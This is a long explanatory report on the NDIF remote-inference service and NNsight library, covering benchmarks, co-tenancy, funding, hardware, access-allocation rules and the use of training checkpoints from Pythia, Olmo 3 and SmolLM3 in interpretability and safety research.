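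Some probes are much bigger. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues include sample code that trains a probe to predict the whole output of one layer of the 405B model from the output of the layer before. The code sets the width to 4,096, which is the width of the 8B model. The 405B model's width is 16,384, so the probe would have about 268 million weights and take up 1.07 GB at four bytes each.

Sending more data is sometimes the better choice. A researcher who downloads one layer's output can train hundreds of different probes on a laptop, while training on the server uses shared processors for each new probe. For exploratory work on a single layer, 3.3 GB is worth downloading. Activations in bulk can help outsiders reconstruct a model's weights, but this matters only if the model is closed.

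### Hooks, reserved nodes and Petals

Without NNsight, a researcher would normally make the edit with a PyTorch hook, a function that PyTorch runs whenever the calculation reaches a chosen module. They load the model, write the function, register it, run the prompt and remove the function. If they forget to remove it, the edit affects every later run. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues count six lines of code for the intervention with hooks and three with NNsight, which uses hooks itself and removes them afterwards.

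NNsight runs local experiments about as fast as similar libraries. Its developers compared it with baukit, pyvene and TransformerLens, three other libraries for working on model internals, on a machine with four Nvidia H100 processors. Each library patched activations in a batch of 32 prompts from a standard set in which the model has to work out which of two people a sentence refers to. On Llama 3.1 8B, all four took between 0.33 and 0.35 seconds. TransformerLens took about three times as long as the others to load the model, probably because it converts the weights to its own format. The developers concede that someone with their own processors should choose a library by its features and ease of use.

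The more important limitation of hooks is that they run in the same program as the model, so the researcher has to run the model too. For a large model, that often means reserving a node, which is one machine in a supercomputer. Nobody else can use the node while it is reserved, and the researcher has to load the weights and set up the software. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed the patching test on a reserved node and through NDIF, on the same kind of hardware. They used Llama models and OPT, an older open-weight family from Meta that comes in many sizes. All times are in seconds.

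| Model | Reserved node: loading | Reserved node: one batch | NDIF: set-up | NDIF: one batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| OPT 2.7B | 1.87 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| OPT 66B | 23.70 | 1.89 | 0.42 | 2.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.99 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.62 | 1.99 | 0.70 | 2.37 |

NDIF is slower on the patching itself in every row, because the request and the results have to cross a network. It saves time only because the model is already loaded. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that working remotely becomes worthwhile at about 3 billion parameters, but the total time for loading the model and running a single batch is already shorter on NDIF with the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT.

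That advantage shrinks as the researcher does more work in one sitting. The reserved node catches up after k batches, where

k = (loading time on the node − set-up time on NDIF) / (batch time on NDIF − batch time on the node)

This gives about 8 batches for Llama 3.1 8B, 27 for OPT 66B and 114 for Llama 3.1 70B. A full patching sweep over 2,000 places in the 70B model would take 67 minutes on the node and 79 on NDIF if nobody else were using it. Grouping the runs into sessions would probably narrow the difference.

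So speed is a weak reason to use NDIF for large experiments, and the developers' benchmark favors it most for short ones. But twelve extra minutes matter little to someone who has no node. The timings also leave out the wait for a supercomputer to assign a node and the days a newcomer may spend getting a 405-billion-parameter model to run on several machines.

Petals, which Borzunov and others published in 2023, instead splits a large model across volunteers' computers. Each volunteer loads a few layers, and a user's prompt passes from one machine to the next. Users can read and change activations between layers, but only on their own computer, so the activations have to be sent to the user and back before the next layer can run.

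For a batch of 32 prompts of 20 tokens each, on a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B, the output of one layer is 21 MB. If the user changes that output on their own computer and sends it back, 42 MB has to move over the network for that one layer, which takes 0.7 seconds at 60 megabytes a second. NDIF can make the same change on the server, calculate how much the answer shifted, and return only 32 numbers, one for each prompt.

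Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared private copies of NDIF and Petals on one server with a single Nvidia A6000 processor and a 60-megabyte-a-second network. The systems were about equally fast at running prompts without interventions. NDIF was set to return the final activations, as Petals does, although it could have returned just the next token. For patching, NDIF was significantly faster. This result is plausible because it fits the arithmetic, even though NDIF's own developers ran the test. The test didn't measure how Petals performs across volunteers' machines in many places, where delays would be longer but the processors would cost the user nothing. Petals also has the advantage that the host never has to run a stranger's code.

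### Sharing one loaded copy

A node reserved for one researcher is idle between batches. Someone who sends a batch to Llama 3.1 70B every five minutes uses the model less than 1% of the time, but the weights fill the processors' memory throughout. Co-tenancy uses this idle time by letting several users' experiments share one loaded copy of the model.

Ordinary serving software, such as vLLM, Hugging Face's TGI and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, already lets many users share a model, but these three offered only black-box access when Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues wrote about them. Sharing is harder when users can change the model's calculation. Garçon, an internal system from 2021, lets Anthropic's researchers attach arbitrary code to a model on a remote cluster. That code could disrupt other people's experiments, so each user needs a separate copy of the model, which soon becomes very expensive with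 the largest models.

NDIF avoided this by accepting only intervention graphs. A graph is a list of known operations, and NNsight covers PyTorch's 217 basic ones. Edits last for only one run, so the next user gets the original model. Users also can't write to the shared weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that users work on a copy of the parameters instead, which is practical for a small part of a model but not for all of it.

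It might seem that nobody could edit weights under these conditions. However, the common edit W′ = W + uvᵀ has the same effect as an intervention on activations, because for any input x

W′x = Wx + u(v · x)

The user can leave W unchanged, read the module's input x and add u(v · x) to its output. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, trains several such pairs of vectors. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give sample code that does this on the server for the last layer of Llama 3.1 70B and sends the trained vectors back to the user. Fine-tuning all the weights still requires a separate copy of the model.

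The main drawback of co-tenancy is waiting. In the version the paper describes, NDIF runs one user's experiment at a time. If each experiment takes two seconds and 30 people submit at once, the last person waits a minute for results. The developers tested this with up to 100 simulated users on a single processor running Llama 3.1 8B. Each user sent a prompt of up to 24 words and saved the output of one randomly chosen layer. The median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, and response times became more variable.

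The load test used very light requests. A session can contain a whole training loop, and if the server runs it as one job, everyone else waits for it to finish. A queue that treats every request alike would then favour the people who send the longest ones. The test didn't include such jobs, so it shows how the service slows down when many people use it at once, but not how one heavy user affects the rest.

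The developers planned to run several users' prompts together in one batch. The model processes the rows of a batch independently, so the server can record which rows belong to whom and show each user's code only its own rows. Users' gradients have to stay separate in the same way. Batching would make better use of the processors, but all the rows move through the layers together, so a user with a slow calculation at layer 16 would delay everyone else in the batch.

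### From graphs to ordinary Python

NNsight has changed how it runs experiments since the paper. According to the project's description of version 0.6.2 on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the library no longer builds up an experiment by recording operations on values that don't exist yet. It now captures the source code inside the block and runs it in a separate thread alongside the model. When the code refers to a layer's output, the thread pauses until the model has calculated it, then continues with the real numbers.

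This makes experiments more like normal programming. The user can write an ordinary `if` statement that changes layer 20 only when an activation in layer 16 is above some threshold. Under the original design, the activation's value did not exist yet when Python read that line, so conditions like this needed special operations.

In the new design, code within a block has to refer to modules in the order the model runs them. If a user reads layer 5 and then layer 2, the run fails because layer 2 has already run. The original graph would have allowed this, because each operation waited for its own module and reading two layers in either order can't create a cycle. Users can get around the restriction by putting the two readings into separate blocks within one run. According to PyPI, a loop over generated tokens with no upper limit also causes problems, because it keeps waiting for another token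 after the model has stopped and the code after it never runs.

The change also weakens the paper's argument for safe co-tenancy. A host can check a list of permitted operations fairly easily, but ordinary Python can open files, contact other machines or fill up the memory. According to the PyPI page for *nnsight* 0.8.4 (November 2026), users write ordinary Python, and the same block runs locally or on NDIF. If the server runs that code directly, it is in much the same position as Garçon and needs other protection. It could allow only approved functions, run each job in an isolated process and stop jobs that take too long, but each of these would also block some legitimate experiments.

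Hosts of open-weight models can accept some risk from running outsiders' Python, since they mainly have to protect their machines and their other users' work. A company would be far more cautious about running it next to a closed model, and may therefore prefer the older graph format.

Frequent releases can also stop old scripts from working or, worse, change their results. The two PyPI pages contain an example. In version 0.6.2, a layer of the small model GPT-2 returns a package of values, and users write `output[0]` to get the activations for all the prompts in a batch. In version 0.8.4, the layer returns the activations directly, so `output[0]` means the activations for the first prompt. A script that sets `output[0]` to zero used to change the activations for every prompt but now changes only those for the first, and Python reports no error. With a single prompt the result is the same,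 so a quick test wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Working remotely makes this harder because the researcher controls only one of the two computers. They can keep an old version of the library on their own machine for as long as a project lasts, but a shared server has to upgrade eventually and may then reject requests from the old version or interpret them differently. Researchers who want others to reproduce their results should publish the versions on both sides along with the code, and check the shape of what they save.

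Newer versions of NNsight also make it easier to run experiments without NDIF. Since at least version 0.6.2, NNsight has included a wrapper for vLLM, so a laboratory that already serves a model with vLLM can let researchers experiment on the model's internals. NDIF's code is also public, so any university with enough processors could set up a similar service for its staff, though, like NDIF, it would have to handle queues and untrusted code.

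## How scarce capacity is shared and pilot users are chosen

NDIF appears to serve its users from seven machines, so its staff must decide which models to keep in memory and how long one person's experiment may hold up everyone else's.

### Who runs NDIF and who pays for it

In May 2024 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University to build the service. NSF said the service would give American researchers a view of large models' internal computations that nobody in academia then had. According to Northeastern's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* (2024), the university builds the software, and the University of Illinois provides the processors through its National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA).

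NDIF is a small project. David Bau directs it with four other Northeastern professors, and it lists three software engineers and an outreach manager. A consortium of 63 universities and colleges helps with training and workshops.

NSF pays the grant in instalments. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a commercial site's copy of the federal record, lists a cooperative agreement running from May 2024 to the end of April 2028. NSF first committed $1,609,400 and had raised that to $6,191,643, or 69% of the announced sum, by 12 August 2025. That figure is more than a year old, so NSF may since have committed some or all of the remaining $2.8 million. The full amount would average $2.25 million a year. A doctoral student who starts in autumn 2026 will probably still be working on a thesis when the award ends.

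The award record also shows that Northeastern planned no subawards, which suggests that it does not pay Illinois for machines from this grant. If so, a larger grant alone would not buy more processors, and NDIF would have to get them from NCSA or another supporter. The original plan was to use DeltaAI, a new cluster that NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* called an ideal host for the project. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues still name DeltaAI as the main source of computing, but NDIF's current pages list Delta, another cluster at the same centre.

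An external advisory board had 11 members in 2025, all from American universities or their computing centres. They include Brett Bode, an assistant director of NCSA, and Sarah Wiegreffe of the University of Maryland. The board advises on strategy, community needs and impact across disciplines. That description doesn't mention deciding who uses the machines, although such a board could reasonably write the rules for access. It has no members from AI companies or organisations that evaluate models for safety, so users from those groups would have to make their case for access another way.

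### What fits in memory

NDIF's *The Fabric* lists two kinds of Nvidia processor, the H200 and the older A40, but not how many there are of each. *Cracking open AI's black box*, a copy of NDIF's home page on another site, lists one node with eight H200s and six nodes with four A40s each. These counts are provisional until NDIF confirms them on its own site.

An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the large node has

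8 × 141 GB = 1,128 GB

The table shows how much of that the weights of different models would take up.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Weights | Left on the H200 node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 16 GB | 1,112 GB |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16 | 140 GB | 988 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16 | 810 GB | 318 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) | 8 | 671 GB | 457 GB |
| A model with a trillion parameters | 8 | 1,000 GB | 128 GB |
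| The same model | 16 | 2,000 GB | Does not fit |

The 405B model and R1 together need 1,481 GB, which is 353 GB more than the node has. NDIF could fit both by compressing Llama to 8 bits, but that would alter the model and leave only 52 GB for all users' activations. Experiments need much more memory than that. Saving the outputs of all layers in the 405B model takes about 4.1 MB per token, so even the 318 GB left when that model is loaded alone would fill up after about 77,000 tokens.

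Each A40 has 48 GB of memory, which makes 192 GB per node. The six A40 nodes together have 1,152 GB, slightly more than the H200 node, but they are less suited to running R1. A model spread over several nodes has to send data between them at every layer, which is slow. A40s also cannot calculate directly in R1's 8-bit format, and converting R1 to 16 bits would double its size to 1,342 GB, more than all six nodes hold. The A40s work better for medium-sized models such as Llama 3.1 70B, which fits on one node with about 50 GB to spare.

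### Models in memory, models on request, and the queue

NDIF keeps some models more readily available than others. The copy of its home page labels Llama 3.1 8B and 70B "hot" and the 405B model and R1 "warm". A hot model is already in the processors' memory and can run an experiment at once. A warm one is presumably stored close by so that NDIF can load it on request. The two hot models together need only 156 GB and would fit on a single A40 node, which would leave the H200s free for whichever large model is in demand.

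Hot-swapping, or loading and unloading models on shared machines as users request them, takes time. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues took about six seconds to load Llama 3.1 8B on their own node and found that loading time grows almost in proportion to a model's size. At that rate, the 405B model would take about five minutes to load and R1 about four. If NDIF first had to download the 405B model from Hugging Face at 125 megabytes a second, that would add nearly two hours.

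Suppose NDIF alternates between the two large models and each swap takes five minutes. To limit swapping to a tenth of the node's time, each model has to stay loaded for at least 45 minutes. A researcher who arrives just as their model is being swapped out then waits 55 minutes for it to return. Shorter stays would reduce the wait but spend more of the node's time on swapping. People who work interactively may suffer most, since someone who spends ten minutes studying one result before sending the next batch could find that the model has been swapped out.

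Once a model is in memory, its users wait in a queue. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that NDIF takes responsibility for the "safe and fair use" of shared models, but the measures they list deal only with safety, and none limits how much time one person can use. The paper describes adding processors and copies of a model as demand grows. That can work for the 70B model, because several A40 nodes could each hold a copy. A second copy of the 405B model would need another 810 GB of memory, so this approach can't shorten its queue.

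It is hard to tell how long the queue is. The copied home page mentions more than 110 published papers that used NDIF or NNsight, and more than 1,200 members of the project's Discord chat group. Neither number measures demand for the hosted models, because people can run NNsight on their own machines and many members of a chat group never run anything. Still, if 1,200 people shared the H200 node equally, each would get 8.4 minutes a week. Typical waiting times for each model would be more useful to someone planning a project than either count.

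### How old the hosted models are

Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, according to Hugging Face's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B*, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. By late 2026, Llama 3.1 is more than two years old and R1 is nearly two. In April 2026, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* displayed Llama 3.1 405B alongside gpt-oss-20B (a small OpenAI model from 2025), GPT-J (from 2021) and an image generator.

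In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones. If the gap has stayed about that size, the best downloadable models of late 2026 are roughly as capable as closed models from the middle of the year. A researcher who studies Llama 3.1 405B is therefore using a model much further behind closed models than the best open-weight models are.

This partly overstates the problem, because NDIF now lets users request models that it doesn't display. It has also added small models quickly. In February 2025, a month after R1 came out, it was hosting "DeepSeek R1 8B and 70B" for all researchers. Those were distillations, Llama models that DeepSeek had trained further on R1's output, so researchers using them were not yet studying R1 itself.

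Size is the harder limit. Some open-weight models now have a trillion parameters, and at 8 bits such a model would just fit on the H200 node, leaving no room for others. Older models also have advantages for some work, because researchers can compare their results with earlier findings on the same model. Sheshadri and colleagues built their 2026 auditing test on Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024. Replacing old models with new ones makes earlier experiments harder to repeat, but keeping every old model in memory leaves no room for recent ones. Loading models on request is a fair compromise, provided that NDIF keeps the old files.

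### The two pilots

NDIF has run at least two pilots that researchers had to apply for.

The earlier pilot gave access to Llama 3.1 405B. On 20 December 2024, NDIF posted on Bluesky that it was looking for researchers to test its system in exchange for free use of the hosted model (NDIF, 2025). A reminder a week later gave the application deadline as 31 December, eleven days after that post.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues thank the pilot's "many early testers" without naming them. They name two early research adopters, Clément Dumas and Gonçalo Paulo, but don't say whether either took part in the pilot. The restriction has since ended. In October 2025 NDIF opened a public test version of Workbench, a browser interface, and advertised it as a way to look inside a 405-billion-parameter model without writing code. NDIF's *Get Started* now describes all the hosted models as open for public use,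 although the NSF-funded machines are for people with a US affiliation or collaborator.

NDIF (2025) announced the hot-swapping pilot on 4 September, seeking help before a future release that would let users load any model from Hugging Face. A post on 26 September invited people who wanted more models, or who wanted to study checkpoints, to sign up by 1 October. Hot-swapping suits checkpoints because one training run can leave dozens, each as large as the finished model and of interest to only a few people. By April 2026, NDIF's home page listed on-demand loading, including of checkpoints, as part of the ordinary service.

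The posts don't explain how NDIF would choose among applicants, but they refer to separate pages and a form for details, which may include the criteria. Neither the posts nor the paper gives the number of applicants, the number accepted, what participants had to report back or how much machine time they used. A list of participants, if NDIF published one, is hard to find.

Outsiders cannot easily judge whether NDIF's pilots widened access or mostly helped people who already had good connections. The pilots could have succeeded as tests either way. A project that wants to find faults in its software has reason to pick experienced users with demanding code, and many of those users already have processors of their own. People without processors would gain most from free access but may be less useful as testers. NDIF could make this easier to judge, without naming anyone, by publishing how many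 people applied, how many it accepted, and how many of those accepted had no comparable machine at their own institution.

Early access made fairly little difference in both cases, because everyone else got the feature within months. It would matter more if NDIF hosted a model that researchers could not study anywhere else, since the pilot users could then publish papers on it before others had started.

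### Four ways to divide the time

Machine time still has to be divided after a pilot ends. Suppose one copy of Llama 3.1 405B is in memory and two projects want to use it. A student needs 20 minutes to check whether a patching result from the 8B model holds in the larger one. A research group needs a full week to train a sparse autoencoder on one layer. The group submitted its job an hour before the student did.

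The table shows how both projects fare under four rules, one of which, the open queue, has two versions. The assumptions are that reviewers take four weeks to decide on a proposal, that a monthly lottery picks two of ten applicants, and that the newcomers' reserve is 10% of each day.

| Rule | The student's 20 minutes | The group's week |
|---|---|---|
| Open queue, each job runs to the end | Waits 167 hours | Takes 7 days |
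| Open queue, one-hour turns | Waits an hour at most | Finishes 20 minutes later |
| Reviewed proposals | Waits four weeks | Waits four weeks, then has an uninterrupted week |
| Lottery | Wins at the fifth draw, on average | Wins at the fifth draw, on average |
| Capacity reserved for newcomers | Starts within a day, if new to the service | Takes 7.8 days, or 70 days for a newcomer with only the reserved time |

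The student does best in an open queue with one-hour turns. The student finishes almost a week sooner than if each job ran to the end, and the group finishes 20 minutes later. Even if ten such students turned up every day, the group would finish in 8.1 days instead of seven. For short experiments, limiting the length of a turn helps more than any method of choosing between people.

Turns are harder to arrange, though, because the group has to stop and restart its training. An autoencoder with 131,072 features for a layer of this model has about 4.3 billion weights, or 17 GB at four bytes each. The usual training method keeps two more numbers for every weight, which brings the total to about 51 GB. At 60 megabytes a second, transferring that to or from the group's own computer would take about 14 minutes each way, so the host would have to store the unfinished autoencoder between turns. This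 is common on supercomputers, but NDIF would have to add it to how it handles long sessions.

Taking turns also works badly when every group has a long project. If ten groups each need a week and the host serves them in order, the first finishes after one week and the average wait for results is five and a half weeks. If they alternate hour by hour, all ten finish near the end of the tenth week. An open queue is also easy to exploit, since a group that submits under five names gets five times as many turns.

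Reviewed proposals are better suited to these long projects. A reviewer can ask whether the group has tried its method on the 8B model, and the group gets a date it can plan around. Review makes no sense for the student, because three reviewers spending two hours each would use six hours of skilled work to allocate 20 minutes of machine time. Reviewers also tend to trust applicants with a record of similar work, which a researcher who has never had access to a large model can't have.

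A lottery removes that advantage and takes almost no work to run. But it ignores the quality of the projects, and a group with a one-in-five chance in each monthly draw has about a 7% chance of going a year without winning. A lottery is usually pointless for projects as short as the student's, because a day has room for 72 of them and everyone can have a turn unless more people than that apply. It makes most sense as a second step, for choosing among proposals for long projects that reviewers have found sound but can't confidently rank.

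Reserving a tenth of each day for newcomers addresses the problem with track records. That is 2 hours and 24 minutes, enough for seven projects like the student's, and it delays the established group's week of work by about 19 hours. The rule needs a definition of "newcomer" that a large laboratory can't meet by registering a new student each month. Counting by research group instead of by person would help, as would returning unused time to the general queue. A newcomer's long project wouldn't fit in the reserve and would have to go through review like other long projects.

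A sensible host would therefore combine these rules. It would run most work through an open queue with short turns, lightly review anything longer than a few hours, draw lots between proposals that reviewers rate equally, and reserve a little capacity for first-time groups. None of the figures above comes from a trial of these rules on NDIF. The right proportions depend on how many long jobs users send, which the project could measure from its own records.

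None of the four rules deals with hot-swapping, where a user may need a different model as well as a turn. Suppose the group is training on R1 when ten students ask for the 405B model during the day. If NDIF swaps for each student separately, every visit takes two five-minute swaps plus the student's 20 minutes, and the group loses five hours. If NDIF loads the 405B model once a day at a fixed time and runs all ten sessions one after another, the group loses three and a half hours. The students may wait up to a day, but they know when their turn will come. A published timetable for the large models would be easy to provide, and many users would find it more useful than a slightly faster queue.

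## Studying a model at different points in its training

NDIF aimed its hot-swapping pilot partly at people who study checkpoints saved during training. A finished model's weights don't show when a mechanism appeared, whether it appeared suddenly, or which stage of training produced it. A researcher with a series of checkpoints can find out by running the same measurement on each one.

Induction heads are the best-known example. An attention head is one of several units that work side by side in the attention part of a layer, and an induction head continues patterns. When a text contains "A B C" and later "A B", the head looks back to what followed the first time and makes C more likely. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, describe how Olsson and others traced these heads through training in 2022. They scored each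 checkpoint with

s = L₅₀₀ − L₅₀

where L₅₀₀ is the loss on the 500th token of a text and L₅₀ the loss on the 50th. The more a model gains from the extra context, the further s falls below zero. It fell sharply between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, just as the induction heads formed. The overall loss curve showed only a small bump.

That timing alone doesn't prove that the heads caused the improvement, and removing them from the finished model would show only that the model depends on them now. To test whether they did, Olsson and colleagues trained new models with a small architectural change that made the heads easier to form. Single-layer models, which otherwise never learn to use context this way, then did so, and in deeper models the improvement came earlier.

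### The Pythia suite

Before 2023, few outsiders could study a model at different points in its training, because developers had published few checkpoints. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the model families then available and counted the checkpoints for the model in each family that had the fewest. GPT-2 had one, OPT two, BLOOM eight and GPT-Neo 30.

The nonprofit EleutherAI led the team that built Pythia, a suite of models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The team trained two models of each size on about 300 billion tokens each, one on a public collection of English text called the Pile and the other on a version with near-duplicates removed. They saved 154 checkpoints of each model: one before training began, ten after steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and 143 at intervals of 1,000 steps up to step 143,000.

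All the models trained on the same version of the data received it in the same order, and a published tool reconstructs the batch used at any step. If the 12-billion-parameter and 1-billion-parameter models differ at step 65,000, the difference can't be due to training on different texts.

One of Biderman and colleagues' own studies relied on this. Earlier work had found that models answer questions better when the relevant terms occur often in the training data. In Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, this link appeared only after step 65,000, 45% of the way through training. It was largely absent from the smaller models throughout. A second study used the known order of the training data to test whether a passage's position affects how likely a model is to memorise it, and found that it doesn't.

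In a third study, the researchers repeated the last 7% or 21% of a training run on text with most pronouns changed to feminine ones. The resulting models showed less gender bias on a targeted benchmark. This is better evidence about causes than a comparison of existing checkpoints, because they changed only the pronouns.

Researchers still use Pythia in 2026, but its models were trained on about a twentieth of the text used for a recent open model of similar size, and the suite covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Even with 154 checkpoints, the suite can have too few in the period a researcher wants to study. If Pythia's models form induction heads in the same window as Olsson's did, that window runs from about step 1,190 to step 2,380, and only the checkpoint at step 2,000 falls inside it.

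### What fully open developers publish

Fully open developers release their training data and code as well as the weights. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, has published the most material on later training stages. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe models with 7 and 32 billion parameters in *Olmo 3* and release checkpoints from every stage of training.

The base model goes through three training stages: pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mid-training on 100 billion tokens of selected material such as mathematics and code, and a short extension that teaches it to handle long texts. Three more stages turn it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example answers, and in direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) then rewards it for good results, such as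 a correct solution to a mathematics problem. Ai2 trained a Think version that reasons at length before answering, an Instruct version that answers directly, and several RL-Zero versions that skip SFT and DPO.

Hugging Face has also released training checkpoints, on a smaller scale. Its *SmolLM3 3B checkpoints* lists 118 checkpoints from the three main training stages of a 3-billion-parameter model and 10 from its long-text extension.

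| Family | Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M to 12B | 154 per model | None | None |
| SmolLM3, 3B | 128, including long-text training | One for each step of the recipe | None listed |
| Olmo 3 and 3.1, 7B and 32B | Numbered series from all three stages | Numbered series | Numbered series, with gaps |

One gap is in the 32B Instruct model, for which Ai2 could release only the last few RL checkpoints because of a "checkpointing issue", according to its *Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct*.

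Ettinger and colleagues also count Stanford's Marin and Apertus, a Swiss family whose largest model has 70 billion parameters, among the fully open releases that let researchers study intermediate stages. In March 2026, Ai2 added Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter family with a different architecture, also with many intermediate checkpoints (Ai2, 2026). NSF, which pays for NDIF, also puts public money into Ai2's language models through a programme called OMAI (Ai2, *OMAI compute now live*).

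Many other developers publish only the model at the end of each stage. *Coopshift* (2026) compares seven model families, including Zephyr, Tülu 3 and InternLM2, whose base, SFT and further trained models are all public. With these three snapshots, researchers can tell which stage changed a behaviour, but not when during that stage it changed.

The spacing of checkpoints matters as well as their number. SmolLM3's checkpoints are 94.4 billion tokens apart, nearly 40 times the length of the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. Pythia is better for studying the start of training.

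### Sudden or gradual

Whether an ability appears suddenly depends partly on how researchers score it. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is then

P = p¹⁰

As p rises from 0.8 to 0.9 to 0.99, P rises from 11% to 35% to 90%. A test that accepts only perfect answers would therefore show a leap even though the model had improved smoothly. Barez and colleagues accept that this explains some reported leaps but not all, since sharp changes also appear in smooth measures, such as the loss on individual examples. In some controlled experiments, by contrast, many attention heads each changed gradually, and only their combined effect looked abrupt.

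*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) gives an example of steady growth. It trained probes to tell true statements from false ones at six pre-training checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B and five of the 32B model. With a million labelled examples, the probe's error on the 7B model fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of pre-training. Mid-training, which uses less than 2% as many tokens as pre-training, cut the error by a further 30%, to 0.105, so a researcher who had only the pre-training checkpoints would have missed a large part of the change. The probe's error on the 32B model started lower, at 0.177 after 15,000 steps, and fell to 0.103 by the end of pre-training.

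A model can also get worse at a task before it gets better. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined a period early in training when language models do worse than chance at completing sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", where the repeated name is the wrong answer. The models had already learned to copy repeated names, but the mechanism that later suppresses this copying was still weak. When the researchers put the mature model's parameters for that mechanism into the early model, its behaviour moved part of the way towards the mature model's. They found similar reversals in GPT-2, in OLMo and on another task, but don't claim that one mechanism explains them all.

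Someone who examined only the finished model would have found the suppression but had no way to know about the earlier failure. The transplant matters most here because it requires weights from two points in the same run and tests the explanation directly, whereas a set of curves would show only that copying came first.

Safety researchers hope to use internal changes as an early warning of dangerous abilities. This hope has some basis, because in several studies a mechanism formed before the behaviour it supports. But Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all of this evidence is retrospective. The researchers found the mechanism in the finished model and then traced it back through training, whereas a developer in the middle of a run would not know which mechanism to look for. Most studies also follow only one run. Runs that start from different random numbers usually develop alike,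 but some differ substantially.

### Which stage introduced a behaviour

Checkpoints from the later stages have been more useful for safety so far. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often each of twelve Olmo 3 7B checkpoints gave unsafe answers to two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate.

| Checkpoint | Unsafe on SORRY-Bench | Unsafe on AILuminate |
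|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Post-training lowered the model's unsafe rate on AILuminate from 35.4% in the base model to 9.8% in the final Instruct model. A researcher with access to only those two models would miss that the rate had fallen to 4.8% after SFT and then doubled. DPO raised the unsafe rate in both versions, and RL afterwards lowered it on SORRY-Bench.

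*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reached a similar result about DPO with a different method, which groups changes in a model's behaviour with the training examples they most resemble, without anyone specifying in advance what to look for. In Olmo 3 7B, it found a group of harmful requests framed as role-play. The researchers ran each of those prompts 50 times on the checkpoints before and after DPO, and harmful answers rose from 39.3% to 70.0%. The method selected these prompts because the model's behaviour on them had changed, so the figures don't describe harmful requests in general. It also needs the training examples, so it can't be used on most open-weight models, which are released without them.

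Neither study shows that reasoning training makes a model less safe, because the Think and Instruct versions also differ in their training data. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Think's SFT stage used about 2.3 million reasoning traces generated by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and the DPO data differed as well.

To separate such causes, a researcher has to go back to a checkpoint and train two versions that differ in one respect. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of how to tell whether a text was in a model's training data, did this with OLMo 2 1B. The researchers started from Ai2's checkpoint at the end of pre-training, ran the later stages themselves and gave a treated model and a control the same post-training settings. They also chose how often to save checkpoints, down to every 200 steps in RL. An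 experiment like this needs both the weights and the optimiser state (the extra numbers that the training method keeps for each weight), which Ai2 had published.

All of the safety results above come from reading answers, which doesn't require access to internals. Probing the same checkpoints does, and it can give a different result. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) measured how well models recall information given earlier in the prompt. In OLMo 2 7B, failures fell from 194 in 400 for the base model to 58 after SFT and hardly changed after that, and the accuracy of a probe for the same information also rose, from 0.787 to 0.953. In an RL-Zero version of Olmo 3 that Ai2 had trained on programming, correct recall fell from 0.590 to 0.510 over 2,400 steps, but a probe trained afresh at each checkpoint showed no trend. The model may still have held the information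 and made less use of it, though the paper adds that failing to detect a trend doesn't prove that nothing changed.

### Comparing internals across checkpoints

The researchers had to retrain that probe because a model's internal representations change during training. A direction that represents truth at step 10,000 may mean little at step 100,000. Sparse autoencoders have to be retrained for the same reason. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) trained a separate autoencoder for each of four layers at each of seven checkpoints in two small Pythia models, 56 in all, and then had to match their features across checkpoints. Covering all 36 layers of Pythia 12B at all 154 checkpoints would take 5,544 autoencoders.

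A crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns one shared set of features from several checkpoints at once, so a researcher can follow each feature's strength through training without matching features between checkpoints. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applied crosscoders to pre-training checkpoints. The drawback is that a crosscoder's features depend on which checkpoints it learns from.

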